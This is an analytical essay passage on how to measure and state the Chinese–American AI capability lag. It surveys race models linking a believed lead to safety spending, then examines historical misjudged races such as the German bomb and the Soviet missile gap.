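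Moonshot's admission that K3 still trailed the best American models is more credible because the company had a strong commercial motive to claim that it had caught up. Its published claim was weaker than those of some American journalists.

### A model statement

A careful statement of a lead specifies the parties, the ability being compared, and whether the comparison covers released or internal models. It includes a unit, a date, a central estimate, and a range with the probability that the true value falls within it. It also includes an account of how well founded the estimate is and what would change it.

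For example, scaling01 used the early benchmark results for K3 to calculate a score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2, and a lag of 5.3 months. The American frontier rises by about 14 points a year, or 1.17 points a month. The bottom of the interval is 1.6 points below the central score, which adds 1.4 months to the lag. The top is 2.7 points above it, which subtracts 2.3 months. The interval for the lag is therefore roughly three to seven months.

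That calculation treats the American models' scores as exact, so 90 percent is too high a probability for the range. The statement below uses 80 percent, which is a judgement rather than a calculated figure. All the numbers in the statement are illustrative.

> On 16 July 2026, the best public Chinese AI model, Kimi K3, was about five months behind the best public American models in overall capability. This means American companies had first released a model with an equal score on the Epoch Capabilities Index about five months earlier. There is an 80 percent chance that fuller testing will put the lag on that date between three and seven months. Confidence in this estimate is moderate. Some other analysts' estimates fall within the range, but at least one analyst put the lag at weeks, and testers have run K3 on fewer than a dozen of the index's benchmarks. A two-point change in K3's score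 would move the estimate by almost two months. The estimate does not cover unreleased models, and the lag will grow each day until a Chinese company releases a better model.

The German broadcaster DW (2026) gave a vaguer version, writing that China had gone from being up to five years behind in "top-tier" AI to "lagging by just a few months". This is probably correct, but readers cannot tell which ability or which models it refers to, and "just" makes the lag sound small. It would also be hard to prove wrong. If fuller testing put K3's lag at eight months, that would fall outside the model statement's range, but someone could still defend "a few months" as accurate.

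The lag given in the model statement depends heavily on the choice of index. Artificial Analysis's index gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, which is outside the statement's range. That doesn't make the statement false, because it names the index it uses, but the shorter figure might be more useful to an official who cares mostly about everyday office work. An official worried about hacking would need a separate statement, which couldn't give a precise lag in months because the results for K3 were too limited.

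A more practical objection is that the full statement is too long. Few newspapers would print two paragraphs in place of a headline, and a busy official might skip the second. A short version could read, "Best public Chinese model about five months behind US overall (range three to seven), July 2026." This omits the level of confidence and the reasons for it, but keeps the facts that readers of the K3 coverage most often lacked. It doesn't address whether publishing even an accurate figure could make a race more dangerous.

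A forecast of the catch-up time needs to be stated separately, with a calendar date. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and expected a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027. scaling01 called this a gap of 11 months, counting from Mythos's limited release in April 2026, but counting from K3's release in July gives less than eight months. People could therefore use the same forecast to make the American lead look large or small.

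## Race models: how the believed lead changes spending on safety

Publishing an accurate figure for a lead could make a race more dangerous if two rivals learn from it that they are nearly level. Researchers study this with race models, mathematical games in which each side trades speed for safety by choosing a safety investment, which may be time, money or performance. The models differ on whether a small lead is more dangerous than a large one, and on whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. Most of these differences come from a few assumptions about luck, hostility and whether rivals can respond to each other.

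### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins by building its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. Precautions slow a team down, so each 0.1 it adds to its safety level lowers its score by 0.1.

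A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. The e stands for enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s_L, the follower can win only with a safety level below s_L − Δ. By going just below that level, it gets a payoff of almost s_L − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s_L. Undercutting the leader is therefore worthwhile when

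s_L − Δ > (1 − e) × s_L, which simplifies to s_L > Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that does not invite the follower to undercut it:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ / e

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. It describes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no side can gain by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, the follower's safety level is s_L − Δ, just low enough to stop the leader from being more careful.

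With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 between the teams, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more chooses complete safety. In a dead heat, both teams take no precautions and disaster is certain. Safety depends only on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, so halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

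### When a side misjudges the lead

The table below extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to mistaken beliefs about the lead, which they do not study. In this extension, the leader applies the formula to the lead it believes it has, while the follower knows both the true lead and the leader's safety level. The true lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5.

| Lead the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
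|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.4 | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Follower | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Follower | Just under 0.4 | Just over 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Follower | Just under 0.6 | Just over 40% |

A leader who believes the lead is only 0.1 gives up half of its safety even though it would have won without doing so. A leader who believes the lead is 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower would get 0.3 by letting the leader win and almost 0.4 by undercutting the leader's safety level, so it undercuts. The leader then loses the race, though the risk of disaster is about the same as with a correct belief.

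In this example, the leader loses the race if it overestimates its lead at all, but small overestimates are the most dangerous. If the leader believes its lead is 0.21, it chooses a safety level of 0.42 and the follower wins with a level just under 0.22, so the risk of disaster is about 78 percent. Large overestimates are less dangerous because they make the leader so careful that the follower can win while being fairly careful too.

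The two sides can also share a mistake, for instance because both trust the same published figure. If both believe the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the follower chooses 0.3, expecting to lose. The follower then wins by accident, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

These percentages show the direction of each effect and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China or worked out how many units of capability correspond to a six-month lag. The follower in the table also knows how much its rival is spending on safety, which real competitors rarely do.

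### Whether knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

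The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the outcome is safest when teams don't know whether they are strong or weak, because they then have no special reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That description is difficult to defend in 2026, when companies can compare their models with their rivals' on dozens of benchmarks.

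With private information, weak teams take large risks, but a weak team wins only if the other team is also weak. With public information, the winner takes large risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. As µ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so the danger falls faster with private information.

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, but their formulas don't fully support this. In the third row of the table, public information is safer than private information, and they acknowledge in the paper itself that this can happen when enmity and µ are both low.

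Luck also changes the result. In the original model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with a probability:

chance that side 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718, not enmity, and d is side 1's score minus side 2's. The number m is decisiveness, or how much a small advantage counts. If side 1 is ahead by 0.1, it wins 62 percent of the time when m is 5 and 88 percent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

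In *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the two are equally risky when decisiveness (m) is about 6. At that level, a side ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. When luck matters a great deal, cutting safety adds little to a side's chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. Sides that can see a wide gap also compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that public knowledge also prevents a side from wrongly believing it is behind and racing to catch up.

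It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early on, when nobody knows what a given investment will produce, and rises as the technology matures. AI companies can now forecast their models' pretraining loss fairly well, which suggests that the race has become more decisive and disclosure riskier. But a lower loss doesn't reliably give a company a lead in any particular ability, let alone win it the race.

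### Followers who gamble

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead always makes the leader more careful, up to the point of complete safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a larger lead can instead make a race more dangerous. Its race lasts many periods. In each period, two states either deploy a technology or wait, and each has some chance of learning more before the next period. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment carries no risk.

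A follower that has fallen behind can't expect to reach that safe level first. If it hates the thought of losing and its existing technology has a reasonable chance of winning, it may deploy at once, even though catching up would have let it achieve the same performance more safely. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower waits until it catches up if enmity is only moderate or its technology is poor. Catching up makes the race riskier in those cases.

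The conditions can be written in terms of one product:

pressure to gamble = enmity × chance that the follower's best technology ends the race in one attempt

Either victory or disaster can end the race this way. If the product is very low, neither state needs to deploy before the technology is safe. At intermediate values a tie is more dangerous than a gap, and at high values the reverse is true. Stafford and colleagues prove this for certain ranges of the other quantities, such as how quickly states learn.

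The two papers disagree because they treat luck and time differently. If the higher score always wins, a follower that is far behind can't win, so it has no reason to take risks. It does have a chance if a weaker technology can sometimes win, but only if it acts before the leader has learned enough to deploy safely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each state always knows the other's level of knowledge, so the results concern the size of the lead, not whether to publish it.

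Safety research can also raise the overall risk of disaster in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is somewhat higher, the follower stops deploying until it catches up, and the overall risk falls. A safety improvement that lowered the chance from 18 percent to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall risk, because the follower would deploy without waiting to catch up. Further improvements would reduce the risk.

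A leader might instead offer the follower something in return for not gambling. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the leader shares some of its technical knowledge and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for winning are high, whether such a deal can last depends on the size of the lead. If the two sides misjudge the lead, they could miss a workable deal or sign one that fails.

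### Effort in patent races

Economists have modelled races over time for decades, mostly races between companies for a patent. In these models, companies choose how much effort to put into research, and nobody can cause a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces work on discouraged followers and on leapfrogging to papers from the 1980s by Fudenberg and colleagues and by Harris and Vickers.

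A follower may give up if it is too far behind. Suppose two companies are equally likely to complete the next step of research, and the leader needs one more step to win a prize of 100. If the follower needs two steps, it wins one time in four and can expect 25. If it needs four, it wins one time in 16 and can expect about 6. When staying in the race costs 10, the follower should continue in the first case and quit in the second. Once it quits, the leader can reduce its effort, so effort is highest when the companies are close.

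Leapfrogging changes this. If the follower that needs four steps had a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough that won the race outright, it could expect to win 20 and should stay in, so the leader would have to keep working despite its large lead. In *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016), companies choose between a standard technology, which costs a follower more the further behind it is, and a "crazy" one, which rarely works but costs the same at any distance. The follower switches to the crazy one when the gap becomes large enough.

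A company in a close race could put in more effort without reducing safety, by hiring more researchers and keeping its precautions. It could also skip tests and hire nobody. The patent models support the idea that close rivals try harder, but they cannot show whether a company would hire more researchers or skip tests.

### What people do in laboratory races

Experiments with patent races partly confirm the theory. In Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo's *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (2008), participants invested most when they were close to their rivals, and in most races one side ended up firmly in the lead. The theory predicted that small changes in the rules would greatly change the outcome, but participants' strategies changed much less. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports that, on average, effort was highest in ties, lower for leaders and lowest for followers.

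*Racing with uncertainty* tested one of the Harris and Vickers models and found less favourable results. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and wide gaps did not turn the race into a monopoly. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap as the model predicted. Together, these experiments give reasonable support to the claim that effort peaks in close races, and weaker support to the claim that followers give up.

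In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play companies in two-player races. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. Races lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of ending the race. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of money, and tied players split the prize.

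Winners and tied players could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Even at the 90 percent maximum, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. A player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the race with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and would earn about 99 units on average.

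The results supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern in the exploratory analysis that followed was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

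The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. Setbacks in the experiment also harmed only the player who took the risk, while in the AI models a disaster harms everyone.

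The strongest finding is about how people responded to what they saw their opponents do, rather than to who was ahead. If companies behave the same way, news that a rival has skipped its safety tests could do more damage than news that the rival is close behind.

### Slowing down together

Rivals who can watch each other over time have another option, which is to slow down on the condition that the other side does the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge improves at its own steady pace. The firms risk a shared disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

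| Effective risk of disaster | Equilibria of the two simple kinds |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Pacing only |

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow at the rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at the rate β as its rival's capability rises. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

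Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, the effective risk is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down and the follower does the same after catching up, both are safe from then on. If the follower will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. In both cases, the follower keeps racing while it is behind. The leader therefore gives up its lead if it slows down, which it can accept only if it trusts the follower to slow down after catching up.

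Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can hide new models for a time before deployment, a firm that breaks the agreement can build an internal lead before its rival notices. For intermediate risks, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. With the same values and a constant risk of 0.9, the model's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.6 units of time, during which a cheating firm could build a hidden lead of about 0.3 units of capability. Public knowledge helps in this model because a firm can use it to reward restraint as well as to compete. It often hurts in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each side makes one choice and can use information only to compete.

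Transparency has a drawback even when firms can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. But when each firm has only moderate trust in the other, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for proof before it stops. If both wait, neither stops first. With still faster detection, stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again.

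How long a leader could pause also depends on where the follower gets its knowledge. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lead gives the leader time to respond because the follower must first close the gap, and the follower does so faster if it relies little on knowledge spreading from the leader. A Chinese company that learned mostly through distillation would slow down if American companies stopped releasing better models, so it could leave them more time than a company with the same lag that did its own research.

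A large and visible lead can create a different danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers a race for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which both sides expect to bring decisive military power. A state that sees its rival about to win might attack first. The paper names three conditions that would each avoid a serious risk of war: the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't know about the project, or still believes it can win. Publishing a figure that showed the rival had no hope of catching up would remove the third condition.

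### Testing the assumptions

Most of these models assume that safety always slows development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this slowdown an "alignment tax", because testing whether an AI behaves as intended takes time. But the benefits of some precautions may make up for the delay, since customers also want models that do what they ask. Suppose that in *Racing to the Precipice* the first 0.3 of safety did not slow either side down. Neither side would gain by going below 0.3, so a leader with an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 could choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.4. If the two sides were tied, the risk of disaster would be 70 percent instead of 100 percent.

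*Strategic Preemption* also argues that the size of a shared disaster does not affect whether rivals wait or deploy, because the same loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. This holds only if a player's choice does not change the risk. In Armstrong's model the loss does not cancel out, because a winner with a higher safety level is less likely to cause a disaster.

The idea that one winner takes everything matters even more. With a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 is enough for complete safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies how much better it is to win than to lose. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely. Racing lowers the level of safety from 1 to 0.85. If that means an 85 percent chance of avoiding disaster, a country that races against a pausing rival can expect at most 0.85. Two equal countries that both pause can each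 expect 1 − W/2, so neither has a reason to race against a pausing rival if W is below 0.3.

In 2026 several companies were selling competing models, and a lead of a few months did not end the race. This suggests that W is low for now. People who expect a decisive winner are usually thinking of a later system that could rapidly improve itself. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would bring decisive military power only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it.

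Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one as well, both sides invest less in safety, because each bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. They also consider states that differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster, and find that a careful state takes fewer precautions when its rival is careless.

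The models also treat each side as a single decision maker, which Marshall warned against in his work on Soviet forces. The formula for the leader's safety uses the gap between the best team and its nearest rival, wherever that rival is. In March 2026, the best models from the top four American companies were closer to one another on Arena's leaderboard than the best American model was to the best Chinese one. If the leading company feared its American competitors as much as its Chinese ones, a larger national lead would not make it more careful.

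More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 67 to 83 percent when enmity and µ are both 1 and information is public. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In this model, mergers can help in some circumstances. Mergers between American companies would leave fewer of them in the race without changing the national lead.

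## Races in which the lead was misjudged: the German bomb and the missile gap

In two well-documented cases, people misjudged a lead in a dangerous technology. During the Second World War, scientists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. In both cases, the United States was ahead before most of its leaders knew it.

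### The fear of a German bomb

Physicists had good reasons to worry about Germany in 1939. German scientists had been the first to split uranium atoms, and they had begun uranium research two years before the Americans, according to HistoryNet. The Germans later rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, used in one kind of reactor, after Allied commandos and bombers had damaged it. The Nobel Prize winner Werner Heisenberg was working for them. These facts were evidence that Germany had started early and had able scientists, but not that it had a programme to build a bomb.

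Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of an atomic bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he began working on it in Liverpool after Germany invaded Poland, because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard had written to President Roosevelt in August 1939, urging him to start an American programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and it became the Manhattan Project. In its peak year the project cost 0.4 percent of America's economic output, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races.

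German leaders considered a similar effort in 1942 and decided against it. The essay gives three reasons: they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war; they needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons; and Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. German scientists continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

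Historians still argue about why Germany did not push harder for a bomb. Walker (2009), in *The Nazi Nuclear Program*, writes that the country had the scientists, resources and will, but its leaders "did not really try". The Federation of American Scientists (1994) credits German physicists with quietly agreeing to play down the bomb's prospects. Secret British recordings weaken that claim, because captured German scientists reacted to the news of Hiroshima with surprising ignorance of how nuclear weapons work. They may have had little knowledge to withhold.

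### When the Allies found out

It is also unclear when the Allies could have known that Germany was not close to a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists says that British scientists learned this by the summer of 1943, made no great effort to alert the Americans, and were not believed. Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, accuses Churchill's government of knowing for well over a year and letting the Americans work on "in the dark". But Preston (2017), in a student thesis, argues that each intelligence source provided only fragments and that the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered. Preston's account more plausibly describes what American officials believed. Some British officials may have been surer, although the lack of visible German activity could also have meant that Germany was hiding its work well.

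General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos mission into Europe behind the advancing Allied armies to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. In Paris, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot told the mission that the Germans had "made little progress". Many of his questioners did not fully trust him, according to the Nuclear Museum, but he named German scientists who had visited his laboratory.

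The mission followed its leads to the University of Strasbourg, which the Allies captured in November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test. The German scientists there refused to talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, found their papers. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later verdict that they were "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in research on reactors.

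### Why the work went on

By then Rotblat had begun to doubt that he was in a race. When he reached Los Alamos early in 1944, he saw how slowly the work was going even with America's enormous resources, and concluded that Germany was unlikely to finish first. He stayed because he thought the Germans might have found a shortcut.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. The remark shocked him, but it was not why he left, according to The New York Review of Books. He asked to go when he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Security officers produced a file accusing him of being a spy. Their chief conceded that it was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

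Rotblat says the most common reason others gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. In his view, most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. These are one man's impressions, based partly on conversations long afterwards. But CERN Courier also reports that few people in the laboratory questioned whether to continue, although it was common knowledge there that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

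A memo described in IEER's *Always the Target* suggests that officials had discussed Germany as a first target and rejected it as early as May 1943. David Hawkins, the laboratory's historian, said the scientists had no idea of this. Fear of a German lead helped to start the project and recruit scientists, but the project could continue without it because officials had other uses for the bomb and most scientists had other reasons to finish it.

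*Are you really in a race?* argues that the mistaken race may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because the United States would have found it hard to justify the cost in peacetime. The decade is a guess, and since governments spent heavily on weapons during the Cold War, rivalry with the Soviet Union might have produced an American bomb only a few years later. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable until 1942, when Germany decided against a large programme, so the case for calling the race a mistake is much stronger for the years that followed.

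### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap followed an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American observers counted 28 Bison bombers. US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, and added guesses about factory space, work shifts and a second factory. In 1956 the intelligence agencies predicted up to 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19, which suggested that the factory built Bisons in batches of five rather than ten. The Soviets eventually built 93 Bisons, according to *Are you really in a race?* Bird and Bird reprint the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of the tail numbers in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

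The agencies were abandoning their bomber forecasts when the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. That December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) judged that the missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. The agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1962, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

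The figure of 500 was meant to give some measure of what Soviet industry could produce and was not a prediction. A footnote in the next estimate, from August 1958, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, explains that analysts chose 100 and 500 arbitrarily for this purpose. Kaplan thinks the 500 came from the old bomber forecast, with "ICBMs" in place of "bombers". The footnote doesn't rule this out, since it doesn't explain why the analysts picked 500. A reader who missed the footnote could easily mistake a limit on Soviet production for a forecast.

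### The forecasts and the count

The table shows how many Soviet ICBMs the agencies expected in mid-1961. The figures from 1960 onward are for missiles on launchers, ready to fire. The later count comes from an analysis of the whole Soviet programme, done after better evidence became available.

| Date of estimate | Main figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | At least 100, perhaps 500, if the Soviets built at full capacity | – | – |
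| August 1958 | At least 100, perhaps 500, if the Soviets built at full capacity | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | About 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for that month) | – | – |
| Later count | 4 | | |

The forecasts for later years were also too high. In February 1960 the agencies expected 350 to 450 launchers by mid-1963 and the Air Force expected 640, but the later count was 91.

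The range of 140 to 200 shows how a range can mislead. It reflected disagreement between agencies, not a margin of error. The Army and Navy were at the bottom, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force were near the top. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* records that every agency thought more than 200 unlikely. None allowed for a number close to zero, and the bottom of the range was 35 times the later count.

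Kaplan says the Army and Navy forecast only 50 missiles for mid-1961 in the February estimate. In the declassified text, their February forecast is about 140, and the figure of 50 comes from the August estimate. Their estimates came close to the true number only in June 1961, so they had not known it all along.

### Good evidence of tests, little of missiles

American radar and other sensors detected nearly all successful Soviet ICBM tests, so analysts knew a good deal about the missile itself but very little about how many the Soviets were building. In a February 1961 note in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Sherman Kent called the evidence on this "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent, who had once fought for numerical odds in intelligence reports, wrote that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers because the threat was so important.

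Analysts estimated Soviet missile numbers partly by calculating how many missiles the Soviets would want. They worked out that 400 to 500 launchers in mid-1961 could severely damage American bomber bases, then considered how close to that number Soviet leaders would try to get. The Air Force thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority", so it forecast more missiles than the other agencies did. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* shows that by August 1960 the agencies admitted these calculations were too sensitive to their assumptions to be reliable.

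Evidence against a large Soviet missile force was accumulating. In August 1959, a panel of outside experts found that the Soviets had carried out 15 ICBM tests since its previous meeting, fewer than the 20 to 30 it had expected then. By April 1960, a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range, classed no other site as probable, and listed four as possible. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of such an effort.

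The Army's intelligence chief argued that dismissing this negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The CIA and Air Force replied, in effect, that failing to find missiles did not prove there were none. This was fair while American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, but by that reasoning almost no unsuccessful search could change the forecast.

The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was huge and needed elaborate launch facilities, and crews could not keep it fueled for long. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. Analysts had wrongly taken the continued tests as a sign that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely.

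### Khrushchev's boasts

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Four months later, according to Bird and Bird, a CIA paper on Soviet statements accepted this as fact. Khrushchev eventually admitted that the SS-6 had been "only a symbolic counterthreat" (quoted in Weapons and Warfare).

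Khrushchev's boasts made a weak missile force look strong, which may have discouraged the United States from pressuring him. They also gave Americans who wanted more missiles an argument that their government found hard to rebut.

### The 1960 election

Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force Secretary who was preparing to run for president, became the leading critic of President Eisenhower's missile policy. One of his sources was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile and stood to gain from larger orders. In August 1958 Lanphier told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the Soviets had carried out far more ICBM tests than the six the agency had counted. Dulles had the claim investigated. The investigators could not confirm it and suspected that Lanphier's sources were counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

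Lanphier also pointed out that Convair tested a missile at least 20 times before declaring it ready, so six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. He concluded that the count of tests was wrong, but he could have concluded from the same mismatch that the forecast was wrong.

In January 1960 the Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Critics saw this as a trick to make the gap disappear. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hostile hearing by asking Dulles why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that he also had new evidence, but much of it was too secret to share. Eisenhower knew how the bomber gap had collapsed and what the U-2 spy planes had photographed, but he did not tell Congress about the planes.

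Outside experts often worked from old figures. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving its estimates to contractors, including RAND, the research organisation that advised the Air Force. RAND's analysts then relied on the Air Force's own higher numbers. To be cautious, they tested their conclusions by assuming as few as 150 Soviet missiles, without knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

John F. Kennedy, another Democratic critic, won the presidency in November 1960. His running mate, Johnson, had learned of the conflicting estimates from Dulles in July, according to Military Wiki. On election day, the official forecast for mid-1961 was still about 150 launchers, so the Democrats had grounds for claiming a gap, but they presented it as far more certain than it was. Other issues also divided the candidates, so nobody can say how many votes the gap won for Kennedy.

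### How satellites corrected the error

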